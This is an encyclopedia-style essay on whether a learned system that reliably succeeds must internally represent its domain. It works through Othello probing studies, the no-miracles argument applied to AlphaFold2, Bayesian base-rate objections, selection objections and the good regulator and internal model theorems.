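# From success to representation: whether a learned system that reliably acts well must represent its domain

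## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The argument from success to representation, which appears in philosophy of mind, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, is an inference from how well a system acts to what it contains. The argument is that if a system keeps making sensible choices, even in new situations, its internal states must somehow encode the things it deals with, since otherwise its success would be a coincidence. Some writers go further and hold that those states are *about* those things, in the way a belief is about its subject. Much of the current debate is over learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

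The board game Othello provides a clean example. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line, and trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a neural network on records of games that listed only the squares where players had placed their discs. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, and its only task was to predict the next item in the list. After training, it nearly always continued an unfinished game with a legal move. This is difficult because a disc placed as black on the fifth move may be white by the twentieth, and the list does not record the change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the natural reaction: "It must be keeping track of the board state".

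Luck does not explain why a system reliably acts well. Suppose a system makes 50 choices in a row, each from ten options of which only one is sensible. If it picks randomly and independently each time, its chance of getting all 50 right is one in 10^50. A machine that had run one such trial every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them. Guessing also fails in Othello, where an untrained copy of the network chose an illegal move more than nine times in ten.

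The calculation rules out luck but no other explanation for success. A system could also do well because it has a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input, or because it uses a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in common cases without tracking what makes them right.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system succeeds reliably, and it goes on succeeding in situations that its training did not include.
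2. Success of this kind needs an explanation, and luck is too improbable to be one.
3. The best explanation (on a stronger version, the only one) is that the system's internal states encode the domain in which it acts.
4. So the system's internal states encode that domain.

An internal state here is any physical or numerical condition inside the system that can vary. One example is the activations of a network's layer, which are the numbers the layer passes on for a given input.

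Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. If the premise says "best", the argument compares rival explanations, and its conclusion could be false even if every premise were true. If it says "only", the conclusion follows strictly, but somebody has to show that nothing else could produce the success. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, takes the stronger line that any system that behaves adaptively must contain states that stand in systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world, because there are too many possible inputs to memorise. Poldrack's example is a greyscale photograph of a cat. The photograph has about 1.5 million pixels, each of which can take 256 values, so the number of possible pictures of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million, and no system could store an answer for each.

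That seems right for lookup tables. Li and colleagues even tested it with Othello by withholding from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network still played legally in those games. But a shortcut is compact too. A system that cannot memorise has to exploit some regularity in its inputs, but it is a further claim that it does so through a state that varies with the board, or the cat.

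### Representation and error

"Encode" in premise 3 is vague, and most writers make it more precise by appealing to representation. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be accurate or inaccurate about it, and guides behaviour accordingly. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the state itself, from its content, the way it represents the world as being.

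A paper map shows the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the paper with its ink, and the content includes the station's being north of the river. If the town moves its station, the ink stays the same but the map becomes wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies this distinction to neural networks. The lower layers turn an input s into a list of numbers, h(s), and the upper layers turn h(s) into an output. The vehicle is the pattern of these lists across all the inputs of a task, and its content might be a property of those inputs, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The upper layers use only the vehicle, so the content can affect the output only through it.

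Unlike a map, a thermostat works without anyone reading it. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, and the bend opens a switch that turns the heating off. The strip's shape varies with the temperature and also controls the heater. If someone holds a candle next to the thermostat in a cold room, the heating stays off. We could say that the strip has wrongly represented the room as warm, or that it has correctly registered its own temperature. The person who installed it cared about the room, but nothing about the strip itself determines which description is right.

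Philosophers care about such cases because, without the possibility of error, standing for something would mean only correlating with it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a toy theory that a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall causes a certain state in an observer, and so does a white wall under a hidden red lamp. On this theory, the state means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it can never be false.

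Information alone has the same defect. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. A natural explanation is that the person misrepresents the object's location. But their visual system carries as much information about that location as it would without the glasses, so measuring information alone would not reveal the mistake.

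Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters to engineers as well as philosophers. In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if a network can misrepresent a word.

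*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop misrepresentation from the list, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither successes nor failures. This is a fair point about diagnosis, since a researcher may well find a representation without first seeing it misrepresent anything. But it would still be odd to say that a state stands for the board if nothing could count as the state getting the board wrong.

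### Aboutness

In philosophy, intentionality means being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with having an intention. An intention to buy bread has intentionality, but so do many other states, including beliefs, hopes and fears. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain the term by contrasting a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is not about anything.

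Aboutness differs from ordinary physical relations in two ways. Its object need not exist, as with a child's beliefs about Santa Claus. It also depends on how one describes the object. Cicero and Tully were the same man, so anyone who sat next to Cicero sat next to Tully, yet Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. These differences are one reason nobody can simply equate aboutness with a causal or statistical link.

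Many philosophers distinguish derived from original intentionality, or aboutness. Derived intentionality comes from users or interpreters. The ink on a map is about a town because people drew it and read it that way. Original intentionality belongs to a state in its own right, and human beliefs are the usual example. A chess computer has states that track the position on the board, but on a common view they are about the board only derivatively, since the computer is our tool. Dennett and Haugeland call this a "persuasive theme" and add that it is not really an argument. They lean toward the view that not even human mental states have a special, original kind of aboutness.

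The argument concerns whether a system's states are about its domain, for example whether the position on a chessboard can make them true or false. Whether the system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all, is a separate question. Theories may connect the two, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes attempts in both directions. Representationalists explain what an experience is like by its content, while defenders of "phenomenal intentionality" hold that mental states represent because they are conscious. If these defenders are right, the states of a network without experience are not about anything in their own right, however well the network plays. But that conclusion depends on their theory, since the argument's three premises do not mention experience.

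### Three conclusions under one word

People who accept that successful systems "encode" their domains may be accepting any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest is the information claim, that facts about the domain can be recovered from the system. In the usual formal version, an internal state r carries information about a feature x of the world when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning r changes the probabilities one should give to x. Writers differ over how strong the dependence must be. Goldstein and Levinstein recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the philosopher Fred Dretske required the state to make the fact certain, given suitable background conditions, while others require only that it make the fact more probable.

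On the looser reading, the information claim is very easy to satisfy. Under the rules of Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so any network whose states preserve the list carries full information about the board, even if it has learned nothing from training. Harding notes that people in machine learning often call any intermediate activation a "representation", so a report of "learned representations" may amount to no more than the information claim.

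The stronger claim, the use claim, is that an internal state corresponds to the domain and that the system's behaviour depends on that state. The natural test is to change the state directly, leave the input alone, and check whether behaviour shifts as it should if the state has the supposed content. Li and colleagues tested the Othello network this way, altering its activations as if one disc had changed colour.

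The strongest claim, aboutness, is that the internal state has intentionality, so it can be true or false of the domain.

Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine that can show how the information claim may be true when the use claim is false. The machine gives a customer a drink when an American quarter drops in. They also imagine that it has a counter that records the number of coins. Suppose that no other part of the machine is connected to the counter. The information claim is true of the counter, because anyone who opens the case can learn from it how many coins have gone through. The use claim is false, because the machine would sell drinks the same way if the counter jammed.

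The use claim is true of state Q, because Q depends on the coin and the drink depends on Q. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was struck on the same metal blanks as the American quarter, and such machines could not tell the two apart. A quarter-balboa that triggers Q counts as an error in the United States, and an American quarter that triggers Q counts as an error in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as an error depends on what the machine's owners want it to detect, so the usual verdict is that Q is not in itself about either coin.

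The same gaps appear in the Othello network. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe, a small model trained to read some property off a network's activations, could pick up the list of past moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out the board itself. The board would then be recoverable from a network that made no use of it. Baker and colleagues add an intermediate possibility, that information may be in a format later stages *could* use, whether or not they do. The signals leaving the eye, by contrast, carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes much further processing. A probe's success is therefore stronger evidence when the probe is simple, but even then it does not establish that the network uses the information.

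Suppose that an intervention does establish use, and that editing the activation for one square changes the network's moves exactly as the rules would require. The edited state could be about a disc on a board, or it could be a step in a calculation over lists, which researchers read as a disc because they know the game. More experiments of the same sort will not decide between these readings. Deciding requires a theory of what makes a state about one thing and not another. Supporting premise 3 with evidence of recoverable information and then reading the conclusion as the aboutness claim would also be a mistake, because "encode" would have a different meaning in each.

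Philosophers and scientists disagree about how far a system's success supports the claim that it represents its domain. Some philosophers of science hold that accurate internal states best explain a learned system's predictive success, which would otherwise be a miracle. *Explaining AI's successes* defends a more cautious version of this view, limited to "quasi-representation". Control theorists have claimed that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of that system. More recent theorems are meant to show that an agent capable across a wide enough range of goals must encode its environment. Other theories define representation in terms of success, so that a state represents whatever best explains its part in the system's achievements. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational believer. Critics answer that attributing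 beliefs in this way only describes behaviour and doesn't identify anything inside the system that is about something. Some cognitive scientists doubt that success requires internal representations at all, since a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed, without working out where it will land.

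## The view that representation is the best explanation of success

If premise 3 is only that representation is the *best* explanation of success, its defenders can draw on an older debate about science. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Their best-known argument, the no miracles argument, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not close to the truth. It goes back to J. J. C. Smart in the 1960s and Hilary Putnam in 1975.

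The discovery of Neptune shows the appeal of this idea. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune within about one degree of his prediction. If Newton had been badly wrong about gravity, this would have been an extraordinary coincidence, so a realist concludes that he was roughly right.

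Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. For any such system, their argument goes:

1. If the system accurately represents the things it makes predictions about, it is likely to succeed.
2. If it does not accurately represent them, it is unlikely to succeed.
3. So, if it succeeds, it probably does accurately represent them.

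Their main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In the 2020 round of CASP, a competition that compares predicted protein structures with experimental ones, AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. AlphaFold2 learned mostly from a public database of known structures, but it makes an initial prediction of a new protein's shape and refines it repeatedly, rather than simply matching the sequence to a stored structure. Rowbottom and colleagues think it would be very unlikely to predict shapes so accurately if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by giving their parts geometrically impossible positions.

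They conclude only that if the no miracles argument is sound for scientific theories, it is also sound for AI systems like AlphaFold2. Opponents of realism, or anyone else who finds it absurd that AlphaFold2 contains accurate representations, could accept this conditional and reject the original argument on that basis.

Even if the argument works, it supports accuracy only on the whole. Le Verrier relied on Newton's laws and on the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets that put the new planet about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. Neptune is only about 1.6 times as far. Rowbottom and colleagues use this case to argue that success is evidence for everything used to make a prediction, taken together, and not for each part. Similarly, a network's good record would not show which of its internal states are accurate, or what they track.

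### Quasi-representation

A network contains no sentences, so it cannot be true or false in the way a theory is. Rowbottom and colleagues speak instead of accuracy, which a map can have too. A harder problem is that many philosophers of science think a model represents something only because scientists use it to do so. If they are right, nothing inside AlphaFold2 represents anything until people interpret it. The 2024 paper replies that leading theories of mental content allow brain states to be about things without anyone interpreting them, and that these theories would cover networks too. The argument then depends on a controversial account of aboutness.

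In their follow-up paper, *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel avoid this dependence. They define quasi-representations as entities that would count as representations if they were about something. They illustrate the idea with GraphCast, which forecasts global weather. Suppose some of GraphCast's internal states rise and fall with the strength of a storm, and its forecast depends on them. These states would be quasi-representations of the storm whether or not they are about it.

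Everything that represents also quasi-represents, so whatever the evidence, the conclusion that a system quasi-represents its domain is at least as probable as the conclusion that it represents the domain. People who reject scientific realism can also accept this weaker conclusion. Of the three claims that "encode" can cover, it is closest to the use claim, that an internal state corresponds to the domain and behaviour depends on that state. But inferring the aboutness claim from success now also requires a theory of what makes a state about something.

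The paper also answers the objection that the notion of quasi-representation is trivial. If a quasi-representation were just whatever makes a system succeed, every successful system would have one, and the argument would establish nothing. One way to avoid this is to specify what a system's states have to match. For example, a network that recognises boats by the water around them has states that match water. It will usually be right about boats, but it does not quasi-represent boats. The argument therefore has to show that a system tracks its intended target, not just that it tracks something.

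### Why a system without the right structure should fail

The premise that most needs defending is that a system would probably fail if it did not represent its domain. Poldrack supports this premise with a reason that goes beyond the impossibility of storing every answer.

Poldrack treats learning as approximating a function that takes each state of the world to the best action. If the system makes no assumptions about this function, it can only try out actions in each state and record which ones worked. When the states are pictures, their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the system could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. Results from one state would also carry no information about any other, so after a thousand photographs of a cat, the system would have no basis for naming the same cat in a photograph turned by three degrees.

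A system can avoid this problem only through built-in or learned assumptions, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. For example, many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. The assumption helps because it is true of the visible world. Poldrack draws on work in physics by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, who argue that physical processes are mostly local and symmetrical and build large structures out of smaller ones. If a network's design matches these features, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) it needs grows only in proportion to the number of relevant dimensions, not exponentially.

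This is a good argument that a successful system must somehow fit the structure of its world, but a weaker one that the system has internal states that stand for things. The assumption that cats can move sideways is in the network's wiring, which stays the same for every picture. Poldrack also has learned states in mind, which do vary with the picture and summarise it in far fewer dimensions. But a summary of fur textures would also have far fewer dimensions, and it might be enough to name most cats.

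A related argument starts from resemblance. If researchers find a part of a trained network whose structure matches that of whatever produced its data, the match is astronomically less likely to be an accident than to be a result of training, which produced it because it improved the network's predictions. This seems hard to dispute, but it explains a resemblance that someone has already found, whereas the argument from success has to show that there is one. Training need not always produce a resemblance. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a deep network may go straight from observations to predictions without containing an explicit theory of what produces the observations.

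Some recent successes at least rule out stored answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics "in one shot". Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have memorised the solution. It may well have learned the techniques from existing papers, but it had to combine them in a way that worked for this problem. A crude shortcut is unlikely to produce such a solution, since one wrong step can ruin a mathematical argument. The result is therefore much better evidence than a high score on familiar exercises, although it does not show what the model's internal states encode.

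### Ruling out luck is not enough

Bayes' theorem shows how much a success should raise our confidence that a system encodes its domain. Suppose a learned system either encodes its domain, uses shortcuts, or guesses, and before any test we give these explanations probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49. The system then passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.9 if it encodes the domain, 0.5 if it uses shortcuts, and one in a million if it guesses.

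To update, we multiply each starting probability by the matching chance of success. This gives 0.009 for encoding, 0.25 for shortcuts and 0.00000049 for luck, which add up to about 0.259. The new probability of encoding is 0.009 divided by 0.259, or about 3.5%. The probability of luck is now almost zero, and that of shortcuts is more than 96%.

Now suppose the test is harder for shortcuts, so that a system relying on them passes only once in 1,000 attempts, and nothing else changes. The figure for shortcuts falls from 0.25 to 0.0005, and the probability of encoding rises to about 95%.

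| Explanation | Before the test | After passing the ordinary test | After passing the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the domain | 1% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| Uses shortcuts | 50% | 96.5% | 5.3% |
| Guesses | 49% | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

The system succeeded in both cases, and luck was not a plausible explanation in either. The difference between them comes entirely from how well shortcuts would have done. So the enormous odds against succeeding by guessing, which make the argument from success sound compelling, do very little to support its conclusion. A success supports representation to the extent that failure was likely under the other serious explanations.

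Shortcuts are a serious explanation of success. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that networks contain internal structures that explain how they generalise, but concedes that models may have memorised some answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Experiments have found networks doing both.

### The base-rate objection

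The starting probability of 1% was arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If we had started at one in 10,000, passing the harder test would have raised the probability of encoding to only about 15%. Passing a second test as hard as the first would then raise it above 99%, but only if shortcuts that passed the first were still likely to fail the second. If the two tests were similar, the second would add little, because a shortcut that works on one will probably work on the other.

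Critics of the original no miracles argument, including P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, made the same point about scientific theories. Even if true theories usually succeed and false ones usually fail, a successful theory is not necessarily likely to be true. If true theories are rare enough, most successful theories will be false ones that happened to work, just as most positive results for a very rare disease can be false positives.

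Rowbottom and colleagues accept that this defeats the argument when it concerns a single theory or system in isolation. They respond by considering how often theories or systems of the same kind succeed, an approach they take from the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann. In their illustration, accurate theories succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate ones succeed 10% of the time, and 30% of all theories in the field succeed. It follows that out of 1,000 theories, 250 are accurate and produce 225 successes, while the other 750 produce 75. Accurate theories therefore account for 225 of the 300 successes, or 75%. The same calculation applies to AI systems.

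This is a neat answer, since it replaces an arbitrary starting probability with something scientists can count. But it works only if we already know how often inaccurate systems succeed. If they succeed 25% of the time instead of 10%, an overall success rate of 30% means only about 77 systems in 1,000 are accurate, and these make up only about 23% of the successful ones. To find out how often inaccurate systems succeed, scientists first need a way to tell which systems are inaccurate. They can't tell this from a record of successes, so they have to look inside the systems or design tests that inaccurate ones would fail.

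### The selection objection

Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of scientific realism, proposed in 1980 that the success of science can be explained without appealing to miracles or to the truth of its theories. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones they keep are successful. This explanation seems to fit learned systems even better. Training repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and engineers then discard the networks that perform badly, so we should expect the remaining ones to work.

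The usual reply separates two questions. Jarrett Leplin, a philosopher of science, compared theories to the finalists at Wimbledon. The qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are great players and not mediocre ones, but not why these particular people play so well, which depends on their technique, fitness and so on. Rowbottom and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold2. If an exact copy of the trained system had come into existence by chance, it would predict protein structures just as well, despite having no training history. So something about its present state must explain its success.

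The reply is right about the explanation of new successes, but it leaves the relevant feature of the present state unspecified. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, develop a version of the selection objection that relies on this gap. They argue that training selects a network for its fit to *patterns* in the training data, not only to individual examples, and so selects for success on new cases that share those patterns.

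To illustrate this, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network on small tissue images from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They measured how often the network gave a randomly chosen cancerous image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network achieved 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and still achieved 0.94 on nearly 35,000 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

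The 0.94 at the second hospital is stronger evidence that the network tracks cancer than the higher score at the first. A network that relied on the first hospital's way of preparing slides could have done equally well there, but it would probably have done worse at the second. This is a real-world counterpart of moving from the ordinary test to the harder one in the Bayesian example.

Pizzochero and Ratti think that the no miracles argument still fails. If "success" requires correct answers on cases that have nothing in common with the training data, networks almost never succeed, and their rare successes are hard to distinguish from luck. If it includes results like those from the second hospital, the network succeeds mostly because of patterns it was selected to fit, so its success is no miracle. They support this with a score from 0 to 1 for how far a new case lies from the nearest training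 examples, measured in the network's internal states. When they compared each image from the second hospital with its ten nearest neighbours, the median score was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They found similarly low scores for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, when it correctly filled in hidden parts of proteins that had entered a database years after its training data was collected.

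One problem with this objection is that selection for patterns does not seem to compete with quasi-representation as an explanation. Pizzochero and Ratti take quasi-representations to be close to what they call real patterns, and they suggest that the network did well at the second hospital because it had captured patterns that distinguish cancerous tissue. If so, a defender of quasi-representation can accept both that training explains how the network came to have those patterns and that the patterns explain why it gets new images right.

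The distance score is also hard to interpret. If a network has learned to ignore differences in staining, its internal states for images from the two hospitals will be close together. A low score could therefore result from good representation rather than from the new images being easy. The increase in errors at higher scores suggests that the network depends on familiar patterns, but any system that had learned about cancer from examples would depend on them too.

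Their objection does succeed against a careless use of the argument. Correct answers on unseen cases don't alone show that a system tracks its target, because training can also make it rely on features of the measuring equipment, the hospital or anything else that came with the data. The evidence is stronger if the system still answers correctly when those features change.

### Doubts about generic networks

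Philosophers of science also disagree about whether whole networks represent their subject matter in the way that scientific models do. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that they represent their targets in one sense, but are best understood as highly idealised models. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, doubts that this is true of generic networks, which are standard designs that scientists apply to a problem using little theory about it.

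On Kieval's account, a scientific representation has to let people reason from features of the model to features of the world. Simple statistical models do this. In a linear model of house prices, the number attached to floor area is how much the expected price rises with each extra square metre, if everything else stays the same. A deep network may have tens of millions of parameters, none of which has such a meaning, and a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Scientists who use the network draw conclusions from its output without reasoning about its parts. Kieval argues that if this is enough for scientific representation, the concept risks becoming trivial.

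Kieval makes an exception for networks such as AlphaFold2, whose designers build in knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2's designers shaped parts of the network around the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. Any real arrangement of amino acids has to obey this rule. Kieval calls such design choices "indirect characterization." They give scientists some reason to believe the network has learned real structure, even when nobody can say what its individual parts mean.

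This doubt does not refute the argument from success, because it concerns whether a network is a representation *for scientists*. A network's internal states could track proteins and guide its predictions even if no human could read them, and Kieval describes the network itself as the user of the representations it learns. But the exception makes AlphaFold2 an unusually favourable example. Some of the geometry that Rowbottom and colleagues mention came from its engineers, not from training. When we know this about a system, we have reason to start with a higher probability that it captures the structure of its domain. We should start with a lower probability for a generic network, and the same success should persuade us less.

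## Control theory's claim that a good controller must contain a model

A defender of premise 3 who prefers "only" to "best" needs a proof that no system could succeed without encoding its domain. The first attempt came from cybernetics and control theory, which study how one system can keep another in a desired condition. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem and concluded from it that there could no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment: "it must". Their paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and some psychologists and roboticists cite it as proof that good behaviour requires an internal model.

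### The good regulator theorem

The theorem involves three variables. S is the state of the system to be controlled, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. For a thermostat, S could be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature of the room. The probabilities p(R|S) describe the regulator's behavior by giving the chance of each action in each state.

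Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome. Suppose S has three equally common states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome A, and in the third it tosses a coin between an action that leads to A and one that leads to B. Then A happens five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to A, the entropy would fall to zero. In general, a regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes could lower the entropy by favouring the outcome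 that is already more common, so it isn't optimal.

The second step removes the remaining randomness. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without changing the outcome. This leaves exactly one action for each state, so R is a deterministic function of S, or R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and call it a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

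The proof shows that some optimal regulator responds to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby claim in their title that *every* good regulator is a model, but they admit in the text that "not all optimal regulators are models". They add that the exceptions are unnecessarily complex, by which they mean only that the exceptions contain needless randomness. A regulator without randomness could still be harder to build than one with it.

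The bigger problem is that Conant and Ashby require very little of a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer putting a ball into a hole. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, which can be anything from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. But the ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest optimal regulator is a putter fixed at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a deterministic function of anything, so by their definition the putter is a model of where the hole is.

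This example shows that the theorem does not establish even the information claim. The putter's angle never varies, so nobody could learn anything about the hole from it. The function h lets us work out the action from the state, but recovering facts about the domain would require inferring the state from the action.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the rival explanations of success. R is an action, not an internal state, and the proof assumes that the regulator has direct access to S. A lookup table with one action for each state would satisfy the theorem, and so would a device that copied its input. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a thermostat that reliably heated a living room to 350°F would count as a successful regulator.

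The theorem still gets more credit than it deserves. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which criticises the view that minds are computations, unnecessarily grants that regulation requires an internal model and disputes only that having one is enough for consciousness. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more sceptical and judges the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

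### The internal model principle

In the 1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. They showed that, for a certain class of systems, a controller can cancel a disturbance perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Heating a house shows why this is plausible. Suppose it is 10°C outside, the target indoors is 20°C, and the house loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Holding the target temperature then takes 1,000 watts. A simple controller might supply 500 watts for every degree the house is below the target. But it would supply nothing at 20°C, so the house would settle at about 18.3°C, where the heat supplied equals the heat lost.

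Engineers solve this by adding an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors and sets the heater accordingly. When the error reaches zero, the total stops changing, and the heater stays at 1,000 watts. If the temperature outside drops to 5°C and stays there, the total rises until the heater supplies 1,500 watts. The integrator can hold a constant value with no further input, which makes it a model of a constant disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would need an oscillator instead.

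This goes well beyond the good regulator theorem. The integrator's total varies with the heat the house is losing, and the heater depends on that total, so the use claim is true of it. But the result covers only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that no equally general result exists for nonlinear systems, which include neural networks. The result also requires perfect control. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets the temperature wander around the target, so the principle does not require it to contain a model.

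Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a much more general version that does not require linearity. It divides the world into a controller, the "plant" that it controls, and an outside system that drives them both. Wonham makes four assumptions:

- **Internal stability.** Wherever everything starts, the states of the controller and the plant eventually depend only on the state of the outside system.
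- **Perfect regulation.** The plant eventually reaches the target condition and stays there.
- **Error feedback.** The controller receives a signal from outside only when something is off target. While everything is on target, its next state depends only on its current one.
- **Detectability.** Someone who watched the whole sequence of the controller's states could work out which state the outside system started in.

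When regulation is perfect, each state of the outside system therefore corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the two change together. The mapping from outside states to controller states is injective (one to one).

The proof is short. Suppose two different outside states corresponded to the same controller state. Because of error feedback, the controller would then go through the same sequence of states in both cases. Nobody watching the controller could tell the two cases apart, which contradicts detectability.

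Success plays a small part in this argument. Perfect regulation matters only because it reduces the error signal to zero, while the information about the outside world comes from detectability, which is assumed. Wonham notes that we could drop that assumption by ignoring any differences in the outside world that the controller's states do not reveal. But then the controller mirrors only as much of the world as its states distinguish. *The Internal Model Principle*, an informal guide to the proof, points out that for some systems this leaves a single state.

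Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that the resulting model corresponds to a very simple kind of Bayesian reasoner whose conclusions never depend on what it observes. The model therefore also differs from the internal models that many neuroscientists have in mind, which the brain revises as evidence comes in.

### A bicycle spring as a model of the road

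Thobani uses a bicycle with front suspension to argue that even the general principle's definition of a model is too weak. The outside system is the ground under the front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring, and the plant is the frame.

1. The state of the ground is its height together with the amount by which that height is about to change. The state of the spring is its length together with the change in its length. Regulation is perfect when the frame is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level.
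2. The ground follows a simple rule. Each change in height is half the previous one, and once a change is smaller than 0.1, the next is zero. If the ground starts at height 0 and is about to rise by 0.8, its height goes 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.55 and then stays the same.
3. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, and the force determines the spring's length, with a different length for each height. So each state of the ground goes with exactly one state of the spring.
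4. All four assumptions hold. The ground determines the states of the spring and frame, it eventually becomes level, and the spring's lengths reveal where it started. If we define the error signal as the change in force on the spring, the signal is zero whenever the ground is level.

By the principle's definition, then, the spring contains a model of the ground. Thobani thinks it obviously does not, since the spring matches the ground only because the ground pushes on it. If the wheel is lifted, the match disappears, so the spring could not be used to predict the road ahead. The spring isn't really responsible for the success either, since the frame becomes level because the ground does. Wonham himself compares the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience" listening to an orchestra.

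One could strengthen the principle by requiring that the outside system have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock's position records the first wave and its radioactive decay records how many waves have come since, so together they determine the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by whether the current wave is high or low, the two groups alternate exactly as the waves do, though the waves no longer touch the rock.

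Thobani says that people could not, in general, use the rock to predict the waves, because the list of states in each group would be infinitely long. This seems wrong for the rock in the example, since "on the beach after an even number of waves" describes half of the high-wave group in a few words. The better objection is that the rock doesn't use the information.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that represent features of the target, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its actions. A one-to-one mapping is not enough, because mappings are easy to find. This requirement is sensible, but it makes the theorem harder to prove. The spring's length affects how the frame moves, so the spring arguably satisfies the use claim as well, but its length doesn't serve as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong about the road. A theorem that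 met Thobani's standard would have to derive representation from success, and none of the four assumptions involves anything like representation. They don't even require the controller's states to affect the plant, so the general principle establishes only the information claim, largely by assuming it.

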